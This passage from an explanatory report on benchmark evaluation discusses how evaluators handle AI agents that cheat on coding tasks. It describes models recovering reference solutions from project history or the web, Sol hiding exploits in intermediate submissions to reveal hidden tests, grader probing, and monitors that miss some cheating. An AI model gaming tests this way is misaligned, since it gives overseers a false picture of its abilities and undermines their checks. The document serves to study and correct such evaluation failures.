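**Closing the loophole** takes more than blocking the route the model used. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving each project's history to a hidden folder, giving the agent a new history with a single entry, and blocking five GitHub addresses. It warns that these fixes may be incomplete. The original history is still on the machine, where an agent might find it by searching the whole disk, and other sites may have copies of the code. In the robot task, three models had found the same description in different places, so Luo and colleagues cut off network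 access instead of blocking particular addresses.

A repair also has to change something the harness uses. The settings for one SWE-bench Pro item contained a command pointing to the reference solution, but the harness never ran it, so deleting it would have looked like a fix but changed nothing. Luo and colleagues therefore replay the recorded exploit after each repair, then run new attempts to look for other routes. If no model passes without cheating, they don't consider the task ready for reuse, because it may have no workable solution once the shortcut is closed.

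**Replacing exposed items** is the only one of these remedies that can test a skill again after a model has memorized the old answers. But new items can be exposed too if they come from public code, as they did in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI first recommended. New items also need to be as difficult as the old ones, or scores from before and after the change won't be comparable.

A range is useful when both ends lead to the same decision, as they did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the ten-run example, the range of 40 to 70% wouldn't help someone who needs a model that passes at least half the time. That range also covers only the uncertainty about the cheated tasks. With so few runs, chance adds a lot more uncertainty.

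**Withholding the result** is sometimes the most accurate option. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it is willing to defend. For Sol, METR published the three figures and explained why it trusted none of them. Publishing them was better than publishing nothing, because readers could see how much the scoring rule mattered. But the figures don't belong on a chart beside ordinary measurements, where readers would probably miss the explanation.

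### How the purpose changes the rule

A public ranking has to treat every entry alike, and applying the same scoring rule to all of them may not be enough. If two models are equally capable, the failure rule will rank the one that cheats more below the other. This is misleading if the ranking is meant to measure capability, but reasonable if it is meant to measure how well agents perform under the rules, and it gives developers a reason to discourage cheating.

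To compare capability, evaluators should run all the models in the same closed environment. Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show that this can change the ranking. In the ordinary setup, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. Under Jain's restrictions, Composer fell to 71.6%, below Opus 4.6 at 76.1%. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 also shrank from about 15 points to 6.

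A test for dangerous capability should prioritize avoiding underestimates, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model without adequate safeguards. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the model would still seem safe under the most generous plausible scoring. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR counted the cheating runs as successes and removed seven faulty tasks, which gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR judged that this was still far from concerning. In the same report, it expected the horizons of OpenAI's models to stay below 20 hours over the next six months, and considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

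METR could not use the same check to rule out a large advance in Sol, whose most generous estimate was above 270 hours. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence is weaker, because a model can depart from a trend and cheating may have affected the other benchmarks too. But a horizon of 270 hours would have been an enormous jump, and METR had good reason to attribute the estimate to a faulty measurement.

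Cheating can also demonstrate a dangerous skill directly. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Those runs are poor evidence that it could do the assigned programming, but they are evidence that it can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An evaluator who marked them only as failures would lose that information.

A test of whether a model can assist with known attacks should count procedures the model remembers. Correct, usable instructions for attacking an unpatched server are dangerous whether the model works out the attack or recalls a published one, so removing remembered procedures as contaminated would understate the risk. But passing this way doesn't show that the model can discover new attacks, and a model that remembers only a flag from a published challenge hasn't shown that it can assist with known attacks or new ones.

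### What a report should state

A report should include the full prompt, with any rules given to the model, and describe the tools and network access the model had. Even wording that seems unrelated to cheating can affect how often a model tries to cheat. Jain found that attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

Evaluators should report which items and solutions were public before the model's training ended, and whether anyone searched the training data for them. If nobody could search it, they should say so, because readers who see only "no evidence of contamination" can't tell whether anyone was able to look.

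*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, audited all 1,300 runs and used a language model to give each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, such as probing the grader, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass. Publishing such scores would show readers how the result changes with a stricter or looser threshold.

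The error rate matters because missed cheating counts as honest success. Suppose an evaluator repeats the ten-run example a hundred times, so 300 of 1,000 runs pass by cheating. If reviewers catch 80% of those 300, the failure rule gives a score of 46% instead of 40%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported that its monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers rejected 13 of those. The catch rate could be lower for kinds of cheating METR hadn't seen.

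A report should also give both the raw and the chance-corrected agreement between reviewers, because raw agreement can look better than it is. Two reviewers on Luo's team agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 of 39 runs (87%), but their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer was consistently harsher than the other.

**Counts by category.** A single cheating rate hides differences that affect the score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that traces each value in an answer to the output of the agent's commands, material the agent was given, or text it typed itself. The method can catch an agent that types the right number without calculating it. But the agent might have remembered the number or tuned it to fit a hint, and those cases need different remedies.

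*FrogNano* (2026), which presents a small coding agent, also distinguishes cheating that occurred from cheating that could plausibly have changed the result. A report should give both counts.

**Scores under each treatment.** The report should give the score with cheating runs counted as failures, discarded, and counted as successes, as well as the score from any rerun, with the number of runs behind each. METR's summary for Sol has the first three scores but not the number of cheating runs, so readers can't tell whether the scores differ because of a handful of long tasks or widespread cheating. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the score alongside the share of passes that were unearned. In the ten-run example, that share is three of seven, or 43%.
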